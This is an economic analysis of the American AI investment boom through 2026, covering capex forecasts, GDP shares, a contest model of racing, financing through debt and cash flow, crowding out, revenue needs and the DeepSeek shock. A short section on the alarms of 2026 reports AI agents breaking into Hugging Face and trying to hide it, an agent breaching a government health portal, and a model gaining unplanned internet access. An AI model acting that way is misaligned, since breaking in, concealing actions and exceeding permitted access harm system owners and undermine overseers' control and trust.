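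Slok's figure of 1.4 percent for 2025 is five companies' worldwide capex divided by American GDP. The Dutch bank ING's figure for the second quarter of 2026 is 5.6 percent, which would be about $1.8 trillion a year. The four biggest spenders were investing at an annual rate of only about $700 billion that quarter, so ING must be counting much more than their capex. Its figure looks closer to the broad technology category in the national accounts, which covers computers, related equipment and software bought by every company in the country, including a hospital's new laptops and a bank's payroll software. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put that category at about 4 percent of GDP in 2025. Companies spend roughly three times as much on software as on computers. The broad figure helps show how much American investment depends on technology,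 but most of it has little to do with a race between AI companies.

A third measure subtracts imports. Carpinelli and her colleagues at the Bank of Italy found that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to American growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imported equipment. Over the first nine months of that year, the net contribution was about a fifth of all growth. American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and many finished servers arrive from Mexico and Vietnam.

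The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes a very large contribution to growth from AI investment that shrank once imports were subtracted. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add only 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2027, or 0.6 counting semiconductor spending that the bank thinks official statistics miss.

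Americans have had to give up less of other goods and services than AI spending's share of GDP suggests, because foreign factories have supplied so much of the equipment. That could not continue if spending reached a wartime scale. If AI took 40 percent of American GDP and half of that went on imports, the country would import about $6.6 trillion of equipment a year, more than Germany's GDP.

### What forecasters expect for 2027

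| Forecaster | 2026, $ billion | 2027, $ billion | What the forecast counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | 720–740 | about 1,000 | Four American companies |
| Goldman Sachs strategists | about 800 | 1,200 | The same four and Oracle |
| UBS | 1,000 | 1,400 | All AI capex |
| TrendForce | 957 | over 1,500 | Five American and four Chinese companies |
| Goldman Sachs economists | over 900 | 1,400 | AI hardware and intellectual property, at the yearly rate reached by December |

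The strategists' forecast comes from *Goldman Sachs* (newmoney), the forecast by the Swiss bank UBS from *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (Asianet Newsable), and the forecast by the research firm TrendForce from *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (Telecompaper).

Much of the apparent disagreement among the forecasts comes from counting different companies. UBS attributes 80 percent of its total to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. If that proportion holds in 2027, those five would spend about $1.1 trillion, close to the lower forecasts. The growth forecasts do differ, from 40 percent at UBS to 60 percent at TrendForce.

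Most of these forecasters also expect spending growth to slow sharply. Goldman's strategists forecast growth of only 12 percent in 2028, UBS forecasts 7 percent, and the consensus forecast that Slok reports keeps spending near 3 percent of GDP until 2029. Oracle says its capex will fall in its 2029 financial year.

These forecasts deserve some suspicion because earlier ones were much too low. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that analysts have raised their estimates of the five hyperscalers' 2027 capex by an average of 183 percent since first making them, compared with an average revision of 33 percent over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

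Aschenbrenner's forecasts were better than the analysts'. In Situational Awareness (2024), he forecast worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year by 2027. If UBS is right about 2026, spending has reached $1 trillion one year sooner than he forecast and is twice what he expected for 2026. The four largest American companies alone will probably spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Company totals include some ordinary investment, which makes his forecasts look a little better than they were, but he was clearly right about the scale when many people found it outlandish.

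His later figures are much harder to reach. He expected about $2 trillion in 2028, compared with $1.5 trillion in the UBS forecast. To get from $1.5 trillion to his $8 trillion for 2030, companies would have to more than double their spending each year, faster than at any point in this boom.

### Building too little or too much

The chief executives of Alphabet and Meta have both said that they see more risk in spending too little than in spending too much. In July 2024 Alphabet's Sundar Pichai told investors that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" for his company. He argued that Google could use surplus data centres for its other products. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. A company that did so might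 be unprepared if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, came sooner than expected.

A small calculation shows why this reasoning leads to so much building. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on data centres now. If it builds and demand disappoints, it loses only $40 billion, because it can still use most of the capacity later. If it doesn't build and demand is strong, it loses business worth $200 billion. Building therefore has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of strong demand is above one in six. Every rival can make the same calculation about the same customers, as the railway companies did in the 1840s.

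The result depends heavily on the $40 billion loss from overbuilding. Google says that about 65 percent of its spending on computing infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and network equipment, which generally last six years. A cloud company with idle chips therefore cannot wait decades for demand to grow, as a railway company could. If the loss were $80 billion, the chance of strong demand would have to be above two in seven.

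Neither Pichai's argument nor this calculation depends on there being only one winner. Claims that only one company can win are rarer, and the most striking is second-hand. The investor Gavin Baker said in 2024 that Larry Page, a Google co-founder, had told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. Page has not said this publicly.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described AI more as a very large market. In October 2026 he called it a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it might be more convenient to spread the capital spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". He thought Amazon's cloud business could reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. By Fitzgerald's count, neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence when reporting its results that month. This is weak evidence about what their leaders believe, because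 executives have good reason to sound sober to shareholders.

Companies that mostly buy AI from others also face this pressure. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said in September 2026 that some AI spending could simply be "table stakes", meaning what a company must spend to stay competitive, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year*.

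### How long does a lead last?

So far, rivals have caught up with each new AI model quickly. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that the gap between the best and the tenth-best model on a popular public ranking had fallen from 11.9 to 5.4 percent in a year, and that the top two were 0.7 percent apart. Prices have fallen too. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. 龙's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were undercutting each other by the summer of 2026. Apollo's *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* notes that, among the world's 20 most popular models, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in tokens used.

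Cloud revenue is growing quickly at several companies at once, which suggests that none of them is about to capture the market. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew by 103 percent at Google, 62 percent at Oracle and 48 percent at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

This record suggests that AI is not a winner-take-all market today. That could change if AI systems became good enough to speed up their own development substantially, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. Zuckerberg's remark about superintelligence makes sense only if he thinks something like this is possible. An executive can therefore watch competitors copy every product and still believe that a lead in the final stage of the race would last.

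### How much rivals would spend on a single prize

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of a contest in which everyone pays and only one competitor wins. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total. If one rival spends x and all of them together spend X, its expected gain is

V(x/X) − x

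It should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. That happens when

V(X − x)/X² = 1

Because the rivals are alike, X = nx. Substituting this gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

and together they spend (n − 1)V/n. Two rivals spend half the value of the prize, five spend 80 percent of it, and a large number spend nearly all of it.

With five rivals and a prize of $50 trillion, each spends $8 trillion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $10 trillion, so it expects to come out $2 trillion ahead. Together they spend $40 trillion, which over five years is $8 trillion a year, or about a quarter of US GDP. For spending to reach 40 percent of GDP for five years, the prize would have to be worth about $83 trillion. Commercial rivalry could in theory produce spending close to a wartime level, but only if companies believe the prize is this large and can raise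 the money.

Their spending suggests they do not yet believe in such a prize. At the 2026 rate, four companies would spend about $3.7 trillion over five years, which in Tullock's model corresponds to a prize of about $4.9 trillion. Jassy's hopes for Amazon's cloud business imply a prize of the same order. If a third of $1 trillion in revenue were profit and investors wanted a 10 percent return, the business would be worth about $3.3 trillion. At the same rate of return, a prize of $50 trillion would need to yield $5 trillion of extra profit a year, or 15 percent of American GDP. Profits that large are conceivable only if AI takes over a large part of the world's office work. Aschenbrenner points out that employers pay white-collar workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, but a winner would have to keep much of that money as profit instead of passing it on to customers through lower prices.

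Imitation shrinks the prize that companies compete for. Suppose rivals can copy so much of the winner's technology that being first is worth only a fifth of the $50 trillion, and the rest goes to customers or to all the companies regardless of who wins. Five rivals competing for the remaining $10 trillion would spend $8 trillion over five years, or about 5 percent of GDP a year.

The model also assumes that a company's chance of winning rises in direct proportion to its share of spending. If research talent or luck matters more, an extra data centre is worth less and every company spends less. The model leaves out the ordinary profits that a losing company still earns by renting out its servers, which would push spending up. The $4.9 trillion is therefore a rough estimate of what companies believe, particularly since some might spend more if they could.

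The hyperscalers could not currently raise the $8 trillion a year that the contest would require. In June 2026, by 龙's account, Goldman's strategists estimated that hyperscalers could spend $1.4 trillion in 2027, less than a fifth of that amount, if they used their own cash flow and the full capacity of the market for safer corporate bonds. Actual spending is already approaching that ceiling, and the four companies' combined free cash flow fell by 70 percent in the year to September 2026.

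### The gap to 40 percent

American GDP was $33.0 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) from the Republican members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) then raised the growth rate, which puts the total nearer $33.1 trillion. Forty percent of that is $13.2 trillion, about 18 times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. To reach that, their spending would have to double a little more than four times, or more if the economy grew in the meantime.

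How long this would take depends almost entirely on whether recent growth continues. The estimates below start from 2.2 percent of GDP and assume that the economy keeps growing at 6 percent a year in current dollars, its rate in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

| If AI capex... | Years to reach 40 percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| keeps growing by 84 percent a year | about 5 |
| gains 0.85 points of GDP a year | about 44 |
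| grows by 12 percent a year | about 50 |

The 84 percent is the growth rate in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The 0.85 points are Slok's estimate of the average yearly rise between 2025 and 2027, and the 12 percent is the Goldman strategists' forecast for 2028. The first line is a reason not to dismiss the possibility just because the present share is small. For that line to hold, though, the four companies would have to be spending about $8 trillion a year by 2030, which would take several times as much finance as Goldman's strategists thought available for 2027.

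A rise of 0.85 points a year is very fast for private investment. Slok calculates that American housing gained 0.5 points a year at its quickest, between 2002 and 2005, and telecoms about 0.15. He warns that a boom this fast could also unwind at a similar pace. In wartime, though, the American military share rose nearly 19 times as fast, by about 16 points a year between 1941 and 1943.

Analysts could easily be wrong again about where the rise will stop. If the 3 percent they expect for 2028 and 2029 is too low by the same factor as their early estimates for 2027, the share would reach 8 or 9 percent, close to what the United States spent on defence at the height of the Vietnam War.

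## Who pays for the AI build-out: savings, crowding out and revenue

For most of the boom, the biggest cloud companies paid for their data centres mainly out of profits from advertising, software and retail. But in the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $26 billion more on long-lived assets than their operations brought in. They now need other people's savings, and a build-out on a wartime scale would require far more than Americans save.

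### How much the economy could spare

In 2024 household consumption was about 68 percent of American GDP, private investment 18 percent and government purchases 17 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because imports exceeded exports by about 3 percent of GDP.

A country can invest only what it saves plus what foreigners lend it or pay for its assets. American households, companies and governments together save about 17 percent of GDP, and foreigners supply roughly another 4 percent, which is the external deficit. Total public and private investment is therefore about 21 percent of GDP. If AI took all of it, leaving nothing for new houses or replacement lorries, AI's share would still be only about half of 40 percent. Wear and ageing also use up buildings and equipment worth about 16 percent of GDP each year, and the need to replace them limits how much of the 21 percent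 could be redirected to AI.

Idle capacity would help much less than it did in 1940, when 14.6 percent of the labour force had no regular job. Unemployment was a little over 4 percent in 2025, and it has not fallen below 3.4 percent since the 1960s. Putting another 1 percent of the labour force to work might raise output by 1 or 2 percent. Employers also have fewer people outside the labour force to recruit, since about three-quarters of American women aged 25 to 54 already have jobs. Hiring more Americans also would not increase the production of chips in Taiwan.

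The table starts from an output of 100 and shows where the resources for a 40 percent share might come from. It assumes that other private investment falls by 64 percent, as American private investment did between 1941 and 1943, and that the external deficit doubles to 8 percent of GDP, well above the record of about 6 percent set in 2006. The second column adds five years of growth at 2.5 percent a year.

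| Source | Within a year or two | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending at the start | 2 | 2 |
| Higher output | 2 | 15 |
| More from abroad | 4 | 4 |
| Less other private investment | 10 | 10 |
| Less household consumption | 23 | 15 |
| Total, equal to 40 percent of output | 41 | 46 |

In the short run, AI spending could reach about 4 percent of GDP before other spending had to shrink. The 3 percent that analysts expect for 2027 is within that limit. Foreign money could raise the share to about 8 percent, and deep cuts in other investment could raise it to about 18 percent. Beyond that, households would have to consume less. To reach 40 percent, they would have to cut consumption by a third, twice the fall in wartime Britain. Spreading the increase over five years would reduce the cut to about a fifth, but only if all economic growth during that time went to AI.

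### From retained profit to borrowed money

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to draw on its reserves, borrow or sell shares.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
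| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
| Total | 175.5 | 201.6 | −26.1 |

Meta's figures come from its published results (Meta, 2026). CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* gives the free cash flow of Alphabet and Microsoft, and adding back their capex gives their cash from operations. Microsoft looks slightly stronger here than it was, because its $39.4 billion of capex excludes leased equipment, which would bring the total to $45.2 billion, and because late deliveries had held its spending down.

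News reports disagree about Amazon's cash outflow because some confuse quarterly and twelve-month figures. For example, *Amazon slides on light Q4 sales estimates, high cash burn* (The Straits Times, 2026) treats an outflow of $7.6 billion as the previous quarter's. Amazon had reported that figure for the twelve months to June. It then reported an outflow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September (Amazon, 2026). The third quarter was therefore $34.8 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025, which is consistent with the quarterly outflow of $33.5 billion in *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

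Cash from operations still covered 87 percent of the four companies' capex, leaving a $26 billion shortfall. In the same quarter a year earlier, they had about $62 billion left over after capex, so their position worsened by roughly $88 billion. At an annual rate, that change would be about 1 percent of GDP. The change is a better measure of the pressure on everyone else's finances than the shortfall, because the companies used to pass much of their surplus on to shareholders, who could invest it elsewhere.

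A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026) notes that Amazon made a profit of $20.7 billion in the same quarter, and that it had recovered from an outflow of $23.5 billion in the year to June 2022. But profit can also overstate the cash a company has available to invest. Amazon's second-quarter profit of $62.6 billion included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its investments in the AI company Anthropic. A rise in the value of a stake can pay for a data centre only if the owner sells the stake or borrows against it.

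This time the shortfall may last longer. Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, according to Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*. Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports that the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expected six companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029. That forecast looks too pessimistic for at least Microsoft, which has a surplus. An analyst cited by Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, expects the four largest to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, $600 billion more than their businesses generate. The $1.8 trillion seems low, because their plans for 2026 and the forecasts for 2027 already nearly add up to it.

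Amazon has turned mainly to debt. According to Freedom Bunker, it raised $48.1 billion of new long-term debt in the third quarter, more than enough to cover that quarter's shortfall. Oracle promised in October to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year.

Some of the borrowing is harder to see because, as Gibson notes, companies increasingly use long leases, joint ventures and special purpose vehicles (separate companies set up to own a particular data centre and borrow against it). A cloud company may also promise the lender to make up the difference if the data centre is worth less than expected. It then carries much of the risk of ownership, even though it may not record the whole debt as its own.

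Companies are also turning to shareholders. Finance.ua, summarising a Financial Times report, says that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and that Meta planned to issue $95 billion with backing from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Meta announced no such sale in its quarterly results, but it did announce a new class of non-voting shares, due in January 2027, which would let it raise capital while Mark Zuckerberg kept control. Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of $2.1 billion a quarter for nearly ten years, so it is evidently preparing for much larger shortfalls. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reports that, according to a company filing, Meta may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

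If the chip makers back Meta's securities, the arrangement will resemble the vendor finance of the telecom boom. Meta is a far stronger borrower than the telecom start-ups were, but a supplier that helps finance its customer can lose both its sales and its money if the customer cuts back.

### Signs of crowding out

Crowding out happens when one kind of spending displaces another by bidding up interest rates, wages or prices. The clearest evidence is in the market for memory chips, which data centres and personal computers both need. Microsoft's revenue from devices and from Windows sold to computer makers fell by 22 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1*. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) attributes the fall to soaring memory prices. Memory prices are probably not the whole explanation, because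 many people had bought new computers just before Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10 in October 2025.

Electricity shows the same pattern in some places. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available when demand is high. That price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed most of the increase to data centres.

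The effect on interest rates is harder to find, but lenders have become warier of AI borrowers in particular. CNA reports that the cost of insuring against default has risen across much of the industry, though Microsoft's remains the lowest among the largest technology companies. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out, have suffered more. Their shares fell as interest rates rose and investors worried that they would no longer be able to afford new loans, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

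There is little sign that AI has made borrowing more expensive for everyone else. The federal government borrows about 6 percent of GDP a year, so it takes far more of the country's savings than AI does. House-building has been weak, but mortgage rates had already reached 7 percent in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Spending on commercial buildings fell in 2025 even though the category includes data centres. Some of that decline followed a peak in chip-factory construction, and tariffs and high interest rates probably discouraged other projects. AI may have added to these pressures, but the other causes are enough to explain them.

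Some of the displaced spending may be the technology companies' own. Meta employed 15 percent fewer people in September 2026 than a year earlier, and Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 workers, which Finance.ua describes as a way to save money. The companies may also need fewer staff because AI does some of the work, so we can't tell from the job cuts how much money moved from payroll to chips.

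### Shortages that money cannot quickly fix

A shortage of either money or equipment can hold spending down. A company short of money cancels orders that suppliers could have filled, whereas a company short of equipment has cash left over. Microsoft, whose suppliers delivered late, had cash left over in the third quarter, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

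The late suppliers were companies that rent out AI chips. Their delays could still be partly financial, because a small cloud company cannot finish its data centre if it cannot borrow. So a rise in interest rates may eventually delay deliveries to Microsoft, even if Microsoft itself can borrow easily.

Goldman Sachs's strategists list electricity, labour and memory chips among the possible limits on spending, according to Al Bayan (2026). More money eases these limits only after a delay, because a new memory factory takes years to build and an apprentice electrician usually needs four or five years to qualify. In the meantime, companies that outbid one another mostly raise the price of existing supply. Hood expected higher memory and storage costs to push up Microsoft's capex in the first half of 2027. AI's share of GDP can therefore rise without a matching rise in computing power.

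The US government allocated scarce materials to war industries in the 1940s, but AI companies get no such allocation and have to outbid car makers and hospitals for transformers and electricians. Even if a government guaranteed every loan, shortages could therefore slow construction well before companies ran out of savings to borrow.

### How much revenue the data centres need

Borrowing postpones the question of who pays, because lenders and shareholders want their money back with a return. The cost depends heavily on how long chips remain useful, and estimates range from three to six years. If equipment costs K, lasts n years and has to earn a yearly return of r, equal yearly payments of

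A = Kr / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

will cover it. At a 10 percent return, a $100 server must bring in about $23 a year after running costs if it lasts six years, and about $40 if it lasts three.

Suppose companies spend $2 trillion on AI data centres over three years, roughly what the four will spend on capex between 2025 and 2027 if forecasts hold. Three-quarters goes on servers and chips, about the share Microsoft now spends on short-lived equipment, and the rest goes on buildings that last 20 years. Assume also that investors want a 10 percent return and that a third of cloud revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. Finally, assume that cloud companies receive 60 cents of every dollar users spend on AI applications, and that software companies and AI laboratories keep the rest.

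| If servers last... | Capital cost per year | Cloud revenue needed per year | User spending needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| six years | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| four years | $530 billion | $800 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| three years | $660 billion | $990 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Goldman's strategists estimate that users must spend about $1 trillion a year on applications before the hyperscalers earn strong returns, which is close to the figure in the first row. The two figures agree partly by luck, since the 60 cents is a guess and some of the capex is not for AI. But shortening the servers' life from six years to three adds about two-thirds to the bill under any reasonable split.

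AI revenue is still well below this. In July 2026, Amazon's AI cloud and chip businesses were each earning at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026), and the two figures may overlap. Reuters' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft's ties to OpenAI brought it $10 billion in the September quarter. Some AI revenue replaces older revenue. Finance.ua reports that Google earns less advertising money from its AI answers and Gemini chatbot than from traditional search links.

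Cloud executives reply that they sell capacity almost as fast as they can install it. Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 percent in the third quarter, the fastest in nearly five years, and Jassy projected growth of over 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. The cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on $46 billion of revenue.

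This is a strong reply to the criticism that companies are repeating the telecom boom, when much of the new fibre lay idle. If Amazon meets Jassy's projection and Microsoft's Azure keeps growing at 48 percent, the two cloud businesses will add about $335 billion in yearly revenue within two years. That is more than half of the $600 billion in the first row, and it excludes Google's cloud, which is growing faster than either.

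Full data centres show only that there is enough demand to fill them at today's prices, and some of the customers pay with borrowed or invested money. OpenAI is unprofitable, so its investors cover part of the bill when it rents servers from Microsoft. Microsoft's contracted future revenue was $677 billion at the end of September, 73 percent more than a year earlier, but it had not grown since June. New commercial bookings were 12 percent lower than a year before. One weak quarter is not much evidence, particularly as a single huge contract can distort the comparison, but a change in demand will appear in bookings before it appears in revenue.

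Revenue that could support the present build-out would not support one on a wartime scale. On the same assumptions, if AI investment ran at 40 percent of GDP for three years and servers lasted six years, cloud revenue would have to be about 36 percent of GDP a year to cover depreciation, running costs and the investors' return. Ordinary customers could hardly pay that much unless AI made the economy far larger, so most of the money would have to come from a government that did not expect a return.

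### Investors' verdict after October 2026

Meta's shares fell by more than 7 percent the day after it published its results on 21 October, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026). Its free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2012. Alphabet lost almost 13 percent, or about $500 billion, a week later, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amazon fell by about 7 percent in after-hours trading, while Microsoft rose by about 4 percent. Finance.ua puts the combined loss for the four at nearly $900 billion.

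The companies that spent more cash than they brought in lost value and the one with a surplus gained, which suggests that investors have started to judge AI spending by who has to finance it. But other bad news complicates the comparison. Google's search revenue grew by 12 percent, down from 17 percent in the previous quarter, and Amazon's sales and profit missed analysts' forecasts. Meta also faces large legal costs. Its shares were at about $602 in mid-November, a quarter below their August level, according to AktienCheck's *Meta Aktie* (2026), though JPMorgan's analyst still expected them to reach $940.

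None of the four abandoned its plans in response. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, and Jassy said Amazon's capex would be "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Unlike the British railway companies of the 1840s, the hyperscalers can't call on shareholders for money already promised, but their existing businesses could pay for most of a build-out at the 2026 pace even if they couldn't borrow at all. Spending much faster than that would depend on investors' willingness to supply new money.

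## The DeepSeek shock and the AI alarms of 2026

In January 2025 investors became alarmed because AI suddenly looked too cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download and adapt it under an open licence. On 27 January Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost over $589 billion, or nearly 17 percent, of its market value. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* cites Forbes as saying that no company had ever lost so much in a day.

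Investors were reacting largely to a claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $5.6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and applies to V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek made R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour, its estimate of the rental price. The company said the total left out earlier research and experiments. The total also left out the cost of buying the 2,048 chips, which at $30,000 each would be $61 million, eleven times the headline figure. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

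DeepSeek's claim was probably honest. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate the computing V3 needed from its size and training data, and predicts about 2.5 million GPU hours. DeepSeek had been efficient, but V3 still followed the usual relationship between computing and capability. But many people compared the cost of one training run with American budgets for whole data centres, which also serve customers and run experiments.

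The day before the crash, the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". In both cases, a rival succeeded at something Americans had assumed they were better at. But R1 suggested that the United States was spending too much, whereas Sputnik had suggested too little. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reports that R1 seemed to have ended the belief that AI required many billions of dollars. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, but The Hill's *Trump* reports that he also said it could be positive, because companies might not have to spend "billions and billions".

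### What changed by July 2025

The big American companies did not cut their spending. Meta had announced capex of $60–65 billion for 2025 three days before the crash, and in the two weeks after it Alphabet announced $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Companies take months to draw up plans of this size, so DeepSeek can hardly have caused them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it, which would make data centres more valuable. By the end of July, Alphabet had raised its plan to $85 billion and Meta to $66–72 billion. Nvidia's market value had more than recovered, and it had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

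Much of what the government did was also already under way. Days before the crash, Trump had announced the $500 billion Stargate project, to be funded by private investors (Meyer, 2025). An executive order the previous week had already required officials to write an AI action plan, according to the American law firm Mintz (2025), and they published it in July. In May the administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, by more than half, though it meant to protect AI. Six months after the DeepSeek crash, the government had no new programme comparable to the research agency that the Defense Department had set up four months after Sputnik.

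DeepSeek had its clearest effect on export policy. Within days, lawmakers and technology companies were calling for tighter controls on chips. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. Officials under President Biden had already considered restricting the H20, so DeepSeek probably hastened the decision more than it caused it. In May the government scrapped a worldwide system of chip limits that Biden's officials had issued a week before R1 appeared. The H20 restriction was short-lived too, because in July the government said it would grant the licences.

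### The alarms of 2026

The most alarming events of 2026 came from American AI systems. In July nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

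Also in July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with 1,171 signatories in a later count. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and could lose control of the result. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for the slowdown to begin immediately.

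On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and coordination between companies and between countries. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and Trump's opposition as obstacles.

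The pauses that followed were short. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It tightened its security during the pause and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that he denied any incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's leaders replied the same day by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people.

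In November computer failures disrupted more than 18,000 American flights and cut off hundreds of millions of Microsoft users. The causes are disputed. Cybersecurity experts cited in The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) suspected that companies were rushing to repair flaws that AI had found in their software. The government said there had been no coordinated attack, and the transport secretary blamed a misconfigured router for the halt in flights. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), officials had publicly linked only one outage, at the National Security Agency, to AI.

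Congress responded mainly with investigations and rules. House Republicans introduced four bills, including one for a board that would investigate major cyber incidents but have no power to regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats, who had just won control of both chambers, signalled plans to investigate AI companies and seek new regulation.

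The sums of public money were tiny. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would spend $100 million, about 0.0003 percent of GDP, to give operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced AI for defence. In the spring the administration had proposed cutting the main civilian cybersecurity agency's programmes by seven times that amount. Moira Bergin, who works for the Democrats on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, said in MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* that one reason for the neglect is that politicians like to fund things voters can see, and voters can't see that a network is secure.

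### Why some shocks release money

Leaders respond to some threat shocks with huge sums and to others with very little. Four features of a shock might explain the difference: whether it was an attack or only a demonstration, whether it had a named enemy, whether people could see the losses, and whether more spending could fix the problem. The table applies these features to American cases, including the 1973 oil embargo as a check.

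| Shock | Attack or demonstration? | Named enemy | Visible American losses | Would spending help? | Public money that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of France, 1940 | Attack on another country | Germany | None | Yes | Military share rose from 2 to 11 percent of GDP in a year |
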